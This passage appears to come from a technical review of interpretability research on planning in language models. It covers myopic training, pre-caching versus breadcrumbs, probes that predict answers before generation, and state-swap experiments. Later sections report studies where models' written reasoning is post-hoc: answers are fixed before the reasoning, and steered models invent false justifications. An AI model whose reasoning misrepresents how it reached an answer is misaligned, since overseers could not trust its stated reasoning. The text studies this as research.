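Distributed alignment search learns a direction from data, so its success, like a trained probe's, may come from what the method learned rather than from what the network computes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this problem can be for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher trains a reversible map from hidden states to a new set of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. If the network carries out the algorithm, swapping those numbers between two runs and mapping back should change the network's output exactly as swapping the variable would change the algorithm's.

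Researchers usually restrict the map to rotations and other linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, under fairly mild conditions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. The main condition is that different inputs always give different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the final states of transformers. A sufficiently complex map can therefore itself compute the algorithm's variable and find a new hidden state that produces the required output.

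In practice, flexible maps can work even when the network can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John and an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the swaps had the predicted effect on 100% of held-out examples in Pythia models with random, untrained weights, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

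A flexible enough map could probably find a plan to write "York" even in an untrained network, which has no such plan. The remedies are similar to those for probes, in that researchers can keep the map simple and run the same procedure on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for this purpose. Swapping an entire hidden state avoids the problem because it involves no trained map, but it can't show which part of the state made the difference.

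## Training a model that cannot prepare for later tokens

The training loss of a language model scores only its next-token predictions. In the phrase "in New York", the loss at "in" depends only on the probability the network gives to "New". Yet linear probes on GPT-J correctly predicted the token after next more often than a bigram table did. Why would a network trained this way hold any information about later tokens?

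*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why a network's hidden states carry information about later tokens. (Wilson Wu is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) One is *pre-caching*, in which the network computes something at one position because it will help at later positions, though it doesn't help with the next token. The other is *breadcrumbs*, in which the information that best predicts the next token also helps with later ones. To predict "New" rather than "Chicago" after "in", the network has to compute roughly where the arena is. If the same information later helps it predict "York", that is a breadcrumb. Distinguishing New York from New Orleans doesn't help with the next token, since both start with "New", so a network that used capacity to do this at "in" would be pre-caching.

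### How a later loss changes an earlier state

During training, the network reads a whole text and predicts every token from the ones before it. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Training adds up these losses and computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the total of a small change to each weight. The network uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but suppose for the moment that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. The gradient is then

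$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The inner sum starts at $j = i$ because computation at one position can't affect predictions at earlier ones. The terms with $j = i$ train the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The terms with $j > i$ train it to improve later predictions, which depend on it through attention. If $i$ is "in" and $j$ is "New", the term adjusts the weights so that the state at "in" becomes more useful for predicting "York". Wu and colleagues identify the terms with $j > i$ as the training signal that encourages pre-caching.

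A text with 64 predictions has 64 own-position terms and 2,016 later-position terms. But in training checkpoints of Pythia 410M, Wu and colleagues found that the own-position part of the gradient was consistently larger than the rest combined. Later-position terms also occur in fine-tuning. *AlphaToken* (2026) derives a similar decomposition for two common kinds of fine-tuning, on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

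*Myopic training* removes the later-position terms. Attention still reads the earlier states, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so the loss on "York" can't change how the network computes the state at "in". That loss still trains the weights that attention uses to read earlier states. A myopic network can therefore learn to use any information in earlier states, but training doesn't teach it to put information there for later use.

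Wu and colleagues define myopic weights $\tilde\theta$ by the condition

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

where the last entry holds the weights at position $i$ and the others hold the weights at earlier positions. If we keep the earlier states that $\tilde\theta$ produces, no other choice of weights at the current position gives better next-token predictions on average. The *myopia gap* compares the best such network with the best network of any kind:

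$$\text{myopia gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta \text{ myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) - \min_\theta \ell(\theta)$$

A gap of zero means that a network can reach the lowest possible loss without pre-caching. To measure the gap, Wu and colleagues train one network normally and one myopically, then subtract the losses. They prove that myopic training converges to myopic weights under certain conditions, including a strongly convex loss. Real networks don't have a strongly convex loss, so the measured gap is an estimate.

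### Ten sines

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task in which it clearly pays. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ from the standard normal distribution and a coin toss $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The network must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The network only has to copy $x_n$ when the coin shows 0, but it needs the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs when the coin shows 1. The function $\sin(10x)$ completes a full wave every 0.63 units, so a feed-forward network needs substantial computation to calculate it accurately.

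The transformers had two layers. With preparation, the first layer computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, where it is no use for $y_n$, and attention in the second layer adds up the ten values stored at earlier positions. Without preparation, attention in the second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers, and a single feed-forward network must then compute a complicated function of all ten at once. These are the losses, divided by $p$ to make the columns comparable:

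| Training | $p$ = 0.01 | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.3 | $p$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A network that always output zero would score 1.26, so the myopic networks learned little or nothing about the sum. One of the three researchers, replying to a question in *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, said the myopic network's loss stayed flat for the whole run of 30 million sequences. More training therefore probably would not have helped.

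Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the normal network after the first layer, and the ten earlier sines after the second layer. The correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe could not have computed the sine itself and the network must have done so.

The normal network computes each sine in advance even when it will probably never use it. At $p = 0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. But the task is designed to rule out breadcrumbs, since the sine computed at a position never helps with the output at that position. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching and does not establish how often this happens on text.

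Multiplication is a less artificial case. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2 Small's architecture to multiply numbers written digit by digit, starting with the ones digit. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the normal network got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic one 26%. The researchers also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten, giving the network more positions at which to compute before answering. This raised the normal network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers to 99%, but lowered the myopic network's from 39% to 5%. The improvement fits the idea that the normal network uses the easily predicted zeros to work on the product. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic network got worse because longer inputs make it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

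### What GPT-2 loses on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens. They compared four versions by their cross-entropy loss on held-out text:

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic, reading a normal model's earlier states | 3.26 |
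| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12, so the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on a typical prediction. Access to earlier positions lowers a normal model's loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28. It lowers the myopic model's loss by 1.93, or 94% as much, even though the states that model reads were never trained to reduce the loss at later positions. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models gain from earlier states.

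In the same *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens*, a reader asks whether it is fair to give the myopic model the same number of training steps when it learns from a weaker signal. One of the researchers answers that any unfairness could only make the gap look larger than it is, so correcting for it would strengthen the case that GPT-2 does little pre-caching.

The myopic model does slightly better than the normal one near the beginning of a text, because it can use all its computation to predict the next token, but it falls behind as the number of earlier tokens grows. The 64-token sequences may therefore understate the gap for models that process thousands of tokens at once.

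A small gap means that a network of this kind could do nearly as well on this data without preparing, but the normally trained network may still prepare a lot. Wu and colleagues split the gap into what each position gains by ignoring later ones and what the later positions lose as a result. If a myopic network gained 0.50 on current predictions and lost 0.55 on later ones, the gap would be only 0.05, even though a normal network would be giving up 0.50 on current predictions in order to prepare.

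The locally myopic model tests whether preparing for later tokens makes GPT-2 worse at predicting the next one. It has the same architecture as GPT-2 and starts from random weights, but at every position it reads the earlier states of a frozen, normally trained GPT-2. Those states already contain any preparation, so the new model can use all its capacity to predict the next token. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens seems to worsen GPT-2's current predictions very little. This small difference doesn't rule out preparation, because a network with spare capacity could prepare without worsening its current predictions.

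Both figures are averages over all tokens, so a model could plan its rhymes carefully and still have a small myopia gap. If preparing a rhyme lowered the loss on the rhyming word by 2, and one token in 500 were such a word, losing this ability would add 0.004 to the gap.

### Larger models

Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their 10 million training sequences weren't enough to train the larger models from scratch, so they continued training the published models, either normally or myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss grows with model size. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

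The trend is suggestive, but the Pythia experiment doesn't measure quite the same thing as the GPT-2 experiment. The published Pythia models had already been trained normally, so each started with whatever pre-caching it had learned, which myopic training then stopped rewarding. The resulting gap depends on how much the original model relied on pre-caching and on how well it adjusted during a fairly short second round of training. The runs also differed in training settings as well as model size. The largest model had a lower learning rate than the smallest and one-eighth the batch size, so it received eight times as many updates.

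If preparing for later tokens competes with predicting the next one, a network that separates the two should do better. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting a special token after every ordinary one. The special token makes the next-token prediction, and its states stay visible to attention for only 64 tokens. The ordinary token makes no prediction, and its states remain available to all later positions. This design lowered the loss at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

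The improvement grows with scale, as Monea and colleagues emphasise, but the special tokens also give the network an extra step of computation before each prediction. One of their control designs has the same extra step without the separation, and it achieves 0.021 of the 0.042 improvement at the smallest size and 0.048 of the 0.068 at the largest. That leaves about 0.02 for the separation itself at every size. The conflict between the two jobs therefore looks real but small, and it doesn't grow over this range. This is compatible with the Pythia trend, because preparation can become more valuable without harming next-token prediction more.

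### Direct, pre-cached and shared

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask the same question about individual features, by which they mean directions in a hidden state. They choose a state, such as the one at "in" in some layer, and split the whole training gradient into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the loss on "New" and passes through that state.
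- The *pre-cached* part comes from the losses on "York", "City" and everything later, and passes through that state.
- The *shared* part doesn't pass through that state at all.

The network uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns at some positions can affect what it computes at others. Suppose it learns to identify a building's city at positions where the city's name comes next. The same weights may then identify the city at "Garden" in "Madison Square Garden hosted a concert", although the city doesn't help predict "hosted". The information would be there as a side effect of learning at other positions, not because it helps at "Garden" or because training encouraged the network to put it there for later use. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, so a small myopia gap can reflect weight sharing as well as breadcrumbs in the strict sense.

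Rofin and colleagues removed the shared contribution from later positions by giving the network one set of weights up to a chosen position and another after it. They combined this with myopic training in two toy tasks. In *Majority*, the network reads ten random tokens and must then output the most frequent one repeatedly. In *Conditioned Majority*, it must output the token that most often followed "A" among the first ten. While the network is reading the random tokens, neither the running majority nor the fact that the previous token was "A" helps it predict the next one.

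Probes recovered both features more reliably from networks that allowed either pre-caching or sharing across the two parts than from networks that allowed neither. A myopic network can solve Majority but not Conditioned Majority. Majority takes one step of attention, and every version of the network got at least 96% of the answers right. Conditioned Majority takes two steps, because the first layer has to mark the tokens that follow "A" before the second can count them. Normal networks got at least 99% right on this task and myopic ones 76%, because myopic training does not reward the marking.

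For larger tasks, Rofin and colleagues measure how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature. They train a network, find the feature's direction $w$ with a linear probe, and train the network again from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. At every step of the second run, they compute the distance between the feature's current value and its final value,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot h_\theta - w \cdot h_{\theta^*}\big)^2$$

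where $h_\theta$ is the state under the current weights and $h_{\theta^*}$ the state under the final ones. The influence of a part is how far it reduces this distance, summed over training.

The method was applied to a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Some pieces on the board don't affect which moves are legal next, so a next-move predictor could ignore them, yet probes can still read them from its states. For these pieces, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero (between −4.69 and 2.74 with 95% confidence). The pre-cached influence is small but positive (0.55 to 3.05), and the shared influence is larger (2.93 to 9.91). Most of the apparently useless information seems to be there because it is useful in other positions, which use the same weights.

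On simple children's stories, a four-layer language model had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times GPT-2's, though the model is much smaller. That may not count against a simple rule that the gap grows with scale, because the two experiments block different signals. As Rofin and colleagues describe their version, it also stops the loss at one position from training the weights that attention uses to read earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues let those weights train. The stories model also trained for only 1,000 steps, which may not have been enough for the myopic version, since it learns more slowly. Probes found grammatical features about equally well in both versions, so the myopic model wasn't missing basic syntax.

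### Features that act later in Gemma

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues estimate the balance from the finished model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They switch off one feature at one position and measure how far the model's predictions move:

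$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for token $j$ with and without the feature at position $i$. $Q$ is low when the feature mainly affects the prediction of the next token and high when it mainly affects predictions of later tokens. Both runs use the same text, so the feature can affect later predictions only through attention, not by changing a word.

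Of the 14,565 features kept, one for the article "An" has a $Q$ of 0.011, as we would expect, since "An" constrains the next word. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code has the highest $Q$, about 13,700. Features related to code and formal structure are common among both the lowest and the highest values.

They then trained linear maps to predict later tokens from Gemma's hidden states, much like one of the linear methods used on GPT-J, and checked which features the maps used. If pre-caching were the main source of readable future tokens, the maps should rely on high-$Q$ features. But the correlation between a feature's $Q$ and its contribution to the maps was negative at every distance tested, up to five tokens ahead. Features that mainly affect later predictions tended to contribute less than features that mainly affect the next one.

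Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis". They argue that the maps can predict later tokens because neighbouring tokens depend on similar information, not because the model has prepared anything. On this view, a map that predicts "York" at the token "in" mostly relies on the information the network is using to produce "New".

That conclusion seems reasonable for linear look-ahead, and it fits the earlier worry that a probe can read "New" and supply "York" itself. It is weaker evidence about how much the model prepares. $Q$ is a ratio, so a low value doesn't mean a small effect on later tokens. A feature that moves the next prediction by 1.0 and later ones by 0.5 has a $Q$ of 0.5. Another that moves them by 0.01 and 0.1 has a $Q$ of 10, although its later effect is only a fifth as large. The maps may also miss preparation that isn't aimed at a particular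 word. A feature that tracks an open bracket in a program could be essential fifty tokens later but of little use for predicting the third token ahead. The network may also use prepared information that no linear map can read.

The Gemma correlation need not contradict the finding that pre-caching grows with scale, because the two results concern different things. The myopia gap measures how much worse a model's predictions become when training can't reward preparation of any kind, while the Gemma correlation concerns only the information that a linear map uses to identify a later token. Scale alone can't explain the difference between the results, since Gemma 2 2B is close in size to the largest Pythia model. A model could rely on pre-caching to follow the structure of a program even if breadcrumbs are what let a probe read "York". Rofin and colleagues also describe pre-caching and look-ahead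 as separate phenomena.

The evidence on scale is thin because it comes from one family of models and stops at 2.8 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of Qwen3-32B. Hanna and Ameisen also find that planning grows with scale, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they use a causal definition of planning that doesn't depend on how the ability arose in training.

### Why it is there and what it does

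How a feature arose in training does not determine how the finished network uses it. The myopic GPT-2 depends heavily on breadcrumbs. It reads earlier states at every step, and without them its loss would rise from 3.40 to about 5.33. Losses on later tokens never changed how the model computes those states, but its later predictions clearly use them.

The reverse happens in the sine task. At $p = 0.01$, the normal network computes a sine at every position because doing so reduced later losses during training. Each sine is therefore a product of pre-caching, but about 90% of them play no part in any answer, and erasing one of those would not change the required answers.

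$Q$ bears partly on each of the two questions. Rofin and colleagues derive it as an estimate of the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but they stress that the estimate holds only near the final weights, not over the whole of training. It directly measures a feature's effect in the finished model. The Gemma result is therefore better evidence about the current effects of the features that look-ahead maps read than about how those features arose.

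Retraining GPT-J myopically could show whether probes still find "York" in the state at "in" when no later loss has shaped that state, but not whether the original GPT-J reads the word from there. Testing the second question requires an intervention such as the Superdome swap, whose result would mean the same whether the information arrived through pre-caching or as a breadcrumb.

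## Reading features of a whole answer from the prompt

A probe that finds "York" in the state at "in" predicts one token beyond the next. Dong and colleagues try to predict features of an entire answer before the model has written any of it. They define each feature by a rule $g$ that turns a finished answer $y$ into a number or a label. For answer length, $g$ counts tokens. They then train a probe to predict $g(y)$ from the prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer. The answer's first token doesn't determine any of these features, so knowing the next token isn't enough to predict them.

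| Feature | Sources of the prompts | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens in the answer |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps in the solution to a maths problem |
| Character | TinyStories, ROCStories | Which of four animals enters a story |
| Choice | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | Which of five options the model picks after a short explanation |
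| Correctness | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Whether the option the model picks is right |
| Factual consistency | CREAK, FEVER | Whether the model's verdict on a claim matches the truth |

The experiments covered four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and their base versions. The predicted lengths and step counts correlate strongly with the real ones in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. The other four features have balanced classes, so random guessing would score about 0.25 on animals, 0.20 on choices and 0.50 on the last two. The probes beat guessing in both the chat and base models.

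### The case for response planning

Probes trained on one dataset also work on another dataset for the same task, though less accurately. For example, probes trained on GSM8K transfer to MATH, and probes trained on TinyStories transfer to ROCStories. The probes have therefore learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

These probes also need little capacity. Dong and colleagues varied the probe's hidden layer from 1 to 1,024 units. Scores levelled off at around 16 units for length and steps, 32 for animals and choices, and 8 for correctness and factual consistency. A probe with 8 hidden units and a 4,096-number state as input has about 33,000 weights, far fewer than a linear probe for a whole vocabulary.

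Length and steps are most readable in the middle layers, and animals and choices in later ones, while correctness and factual consistency are about equally readable in all layers after the first few. Dong and colleagues take the increase in readability over the layers as a sign of learned computation rather than simple correlations in the word vectors. That seems right, but a network that gradually computes what a question is about would show a similar increase without having chosen an answer.

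They also compared probes for length and animals across ten chat models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family the probes did better on larger models, but they could do worse on a large model from one family than on a smaller one from another.

Dong and colleagues then applied the probes at successive points in the answer, stopping just before the word that reveals the animal. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models first outline the answer, then process mainly local wording, and finally represent the outcome more clearly as context accumulates. However, they reused probes from the earlier experiments instead of training new ones for each point in the answer. In the middle of a sentence, the network may encode the same information in different directions, which an old probe would miss. Training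 a new probe at each point would show whether the information had faded.

Finally, Dong and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own estimates. They asked each model to estimate the length of its answer in tokens before writing it, and compared the estimate with the length of the answer it gave when not asked for one. The rank correlation was near zero for base models, even with worked examples in the prompt, and only slightly higher for most chat models. The probes did far better, which Dong and colleagues interpret as a gap between implicit planning and explicit self-awareness. But the probes were trained on many real answer lengths from the same model, while the model was given at most a few examples, so its poor estimates may just reflect a lack of practice at estimating in tokens.

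### What the question gives away

Random guessing is a weak baseline for most of these features, because a reader could often predict them from the question. One of the maths problems describes a farm with 60 mango trees and five fewer than half as many coconut trees, and asks for the total. Solving it takes a division, a subtraction and an addition, so a reader can see roughly how many steps the answer will have. Harder problems need more steps in both GSM8K and MATH, so a probe that measured only difficulty would transfer between them. Difficulty also predicts whether an answer will be correct. A probe could learn that a model tends to get obscure medical questions wrong, and use that to predict correctness without detecting anything about which option the model will pick.

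The animals make a better test. In one example, the story begins with a big car named Dependable, and the model's next sentence introduces a chatty parrot. Nothing about the car suggests a parrot. If a probe could still predict the animal, the model might well have chosen it in advance.

### Swapping the last state of the prompt

To test this, Hanna and Ameisen took the first sentences of 1,000 TinyStories and had each model add a sentence that introduces an animal. They kept only the stories whose animal was among that model's four most common, typically 600 or more stories, and trained probes with 64 hidden units to predict the animal from the state at the prompt's last token. For Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes reached a macro F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first, similar to the original result. Macro F1 averages a score for each animal, and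 1 is perfect.

The probes scored close to 0.6 on Qwen3 8B and 32B but below 0.5 on the other Qwen3 models, including 14B, so they didn't always do better on larger models. The test set had about 120 stories, which gives each score a margin of error of nearly 0.09, so some of the difference could be chance.

Next, they paired each prompt with a random prompt that had led to a different animal. They replaced the state at the first prompt's last token with the state from the second, in every layer at once, and let the model write. The continuation must then begin with the same word as the second prompt's continuation, and any later token that attends to that position receives information from the second prompt's states. If a state at that position determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should appear.

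It did so in under 10% of cases in every model, and the animal changed at all in under 30%. So the model usually wrote its original animal, even though the states the probe had used to predict it were gone.

Even the successful switches may not be evidence of a stored choice. If the swap only disturbed the model, and 30% of stories got a new animal at random from the other three common ones, a third of those, or 10% of all stories, would match the second prompt by chance. This check is rough, because both percentages are upper limits and a disturbed model could also produce a less common animal.

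### One scene behind the state and the animal

A common cause would explain both the probe's success and the failure of the swap. For example, a story might open in a garden. The state at the end of the prompt reflects the garden, because the model needs the setting to begin its next sentence. A probe can learn that this model often puts rabbits in gardens. When the model later names an animal, it attends to the garden in the first sentence again and writes "rabbit". Replacing the state at the end of the prompt doesn't remove the garden from the first sentence, so the model still writes "rabbit".

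The scores in the early layers fit this explanation. After two or three layers, the last position can have done little more than collect cues from the opening sentence, yet the Llama probe already predicts the animal about as well as it does at any later layer. Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal rarely lead up to it. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" enters a garage where a father and daughter are polishing their car, but "small, curious" could describe many other animals.

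The swap doesn't rule out an early choice, however. It replaced the states at one position and left the rest of the prompt intact, so the model could have chosen "fox" at an earlier token and read the choice from there. It could also have chosen "fox" at the last token, lost that choice in the swap, and worked out the same animal again from the opening sentence. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that Llama 3 responded to the swap more than the other models did. Llama 3 is the only model in the test that Dong and colleagues also studied, so the result is weakest for the model most relevant to their claim.

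Swapping the states at more tokens could narrow this down. Every prompt ends with the same instruction to continue the story, so a researcher could replace the states at all of the instruction's tokens and leave only the opening sentence untouched. If the animal then switched, the instruction's states would be carrying the information about which animal appears. As a control, the researcher should also swap in states from a different story with the same animal, to measure how often the disturbance alone changes the animal.

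### Forecasts before the reasoning

The same question arises for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a researcher can predict the answer from the model's internal states on the prompt, the reasoning may have contributed little. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to forecast events from news articles. A typical question is which court will hold a hearing. The model reasons, answers, and states a probability that its answer is right.

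Probes trained on the 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether its forecast will turn out correct can, at the end of the prompt, rank a correct forecast above an incorrect one about 76% of the time. This is no worse than the probability the model gives after reasoning. But as with Dong and colleagues' exam questions, these probes predict correctness and don't identify the answer. They may largely detect whether the question is easy. The model is correct 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mention the right answer, compared with roughly 30% when they don't.

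Sarfati and colleagues found the early answer without a probe, by giving a 32-billion-parameter version an empty reasoning section and making it answer at once. This forced answer matched the model's most common answer after free reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from a different news source. Reasoning barely changed the stated confidence (a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set) and raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

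The paper concludes that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". The agreement between the forced run and the reasoned run is striking on questions with open-ended answers, where chance matches would be rare. But both runs start from the same articles, so the same evidence could lead them to the same answer. Two students may both write "Paris", one immediately and the other after ten minutes of thought, without the second having decided at the start. The two runs also disagree on a third of the main questions.

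The forced run also yields a probability for each candidate answer, which shows how firm the early answer is. Sarfati and colleagues take the eight most probable candidates, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy, using natural logarithms. On the test questions it ranges from 0 to about 2.1, which is roughly the maximum for eight candidates, so in the most extreme cases the "early answer" is barely ahead of seven others. These are the accuracies when the questions are split into thirds by entropy:

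| Spread of the early answer | Forced answer correct | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Reasoning mostly increased the probability of the leading candidate. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and ended with the same wrong answer in 72%. This suggests that the candidate that leads early usually becomes the final answer. It doesn't show that the model stops considering alternatives, because the right answer was usually missing from the candidates, and more reasoning can't add evidence that the prompt lacks.

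How early a probe can read the answer also depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its states partway through the reasoning, and asks a second language model whether the text so far contains a final answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probes succeed well before the second model finds an answer in the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer becomes readable more gradually. The second model is a useful text-only comparison, but it only checks whether the text already contains an answer. A stricter baseline would have it predict the final answer, as the probe does, using the question and the reasoning so far.

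### Steering towards the other answer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combine early probes with steering. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible. Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe reads the model's state at the colon.

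The probe is simple. Averaging the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no" gives $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$, and the difference is a direction $w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$. A new state gets a score for how closely it points along $w$. The AUC in the table is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is again chance. Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct responses per model and task, replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a version altered to imply the wrong answer, and counted how many answers changed. The ranges cover the five models:

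| Task | Probe AUC | Changed with no reasoning | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On the anachronism task, Qwen 2.5 1.5B is right only 67% of the time after reasoning, yet the probe predicts its answers almost perfectly, including the mistakes. So the probe can't just be detecting the right answer, and the state must reflect how this particular model tends to respond. A predictor trained on the text with the model's own answers as labels might learn the same tendencies, so a text baseline would still be useful.

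Probes do worst on logical deduction, which is also where reasoning tends to improve accuracy most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers during the reasoning. But for Qwen 2.5 3B, removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers, so the model could evidently reach them without the written steps, even though the probe could barely read them at the colon (AUC 0.690).

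To steer the model, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to its states while it wrote its reasoning and answer, which often reversed the answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. These reversed fewer answers in every model and task, but they still reversed many in the smaller models, often close to the 50% expected if the model were guessing.

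The steered reasoning sometimes adapts to the new answer. In one case, a model justifies its answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another, a model correctly states that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejects that same statement. Cox and colleagues argue that such errors are too orderly to come from a model whose reasoning has simply collapsed. That is plausible for these examples, but many of the reversals came with incoherent reasoning. In a sample of 200 steered responses, a judging model classified 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow.

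A bigger problem is that the steering left the states that the probe had read unchanged. It began after the colon and continued through every later token, including those of the final answer. The experiment shows that a direction found before the reasoning can shift the answer when added to later tokens, but not that the original state at the colon influenced the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from biasing the final answer directly, and they leave open whether the steering changed an early commitment.

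The steering method also failed on GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Probes on this model were much weaker on three of the tasks. On the anachronism task, the probe's AUC was still above 0.9, but steering had almost no more effect than random directions did. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they have written and less on an early leaning toward an answer. They tested only one such model with one steering method, so this is little more than a guess.

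### A settled answer or a likely one

A probe can have a high AUC even if no answer is settled in advance. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time on half the questions and "no" 90% of the time on the other half. A probe that only tells the two halves apart has an AUC of 0.9, even though each answer still depends on random sampling as the model writes.

Running the same prompt many times shows how much the answer varies. Sarfati and colleagues did this with their 8-billion-parameter forecaster. Even at the lowest sampling temperature they tried, which keeps the model close to its most probable words, only about 66% of runs gave the most common answer to a question, so the prompt made that answer likely but didn't determine it. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) samples several answers to each prompt and trains a separate predictor to forecast, from the prompt's states, the whole distribution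 of the answers' average hidden states. Such a forecast could distinguish a prompt with one probable answer from a prompt with two, which a probe trained on a single greedy answer can't do.

Repeated runs can't show when the model arrives at an answer, though. A model asked for the capital of France will say "Paris" every time, whether it settles on the word before its reasoning or works it out at the end. Giving the model misleading reasoning is more informative, because the text then conflicts with the model's early leaning. On anachronisms, every model followed the text in more than half the cases, even though the probes were nearly perfect. Cox and colleagues describe these answers as formed early but "held defeasibly". It may be more accurate to say that the answers are likely given the reasoning the model would normally write.

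The most direct test would change only the states before the reasoning. A researcher could take two prompts with opposite answers, swap the states at the tokens between the question and the reasoning, and supply the original reasoning word for word. If the answer switched, the early states would have determined it without acting through the written reasoning. If it didn't switch, the researcher could repeat the swap and let the model write its own reasoning, to see whether the early states affect the answer by changing that reasoning.

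## Planned words in short sentences and rhyming couplets

The animal in a story is a poor test of planning because the words before it seldom depend on which animal is coming. The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write the article before it names the profession, and the right article depends on the profession. Similarly, the words in the second line of a rhyming couplet have to make sense and lead to a word with a particular sound.

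### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen call a model's behaviour planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word at k = 2 or beyond causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model can plan forward without planning backward. Given "The capital of Texas", it writes "is" and then "Austin". A representation of Austin may already be present at "Texas", and if erasing it there stops the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. But the model would write "is" whatever the city was called, so the Austin representation probably doesn't influence that word. Without that influence, the model isn't planning backward.

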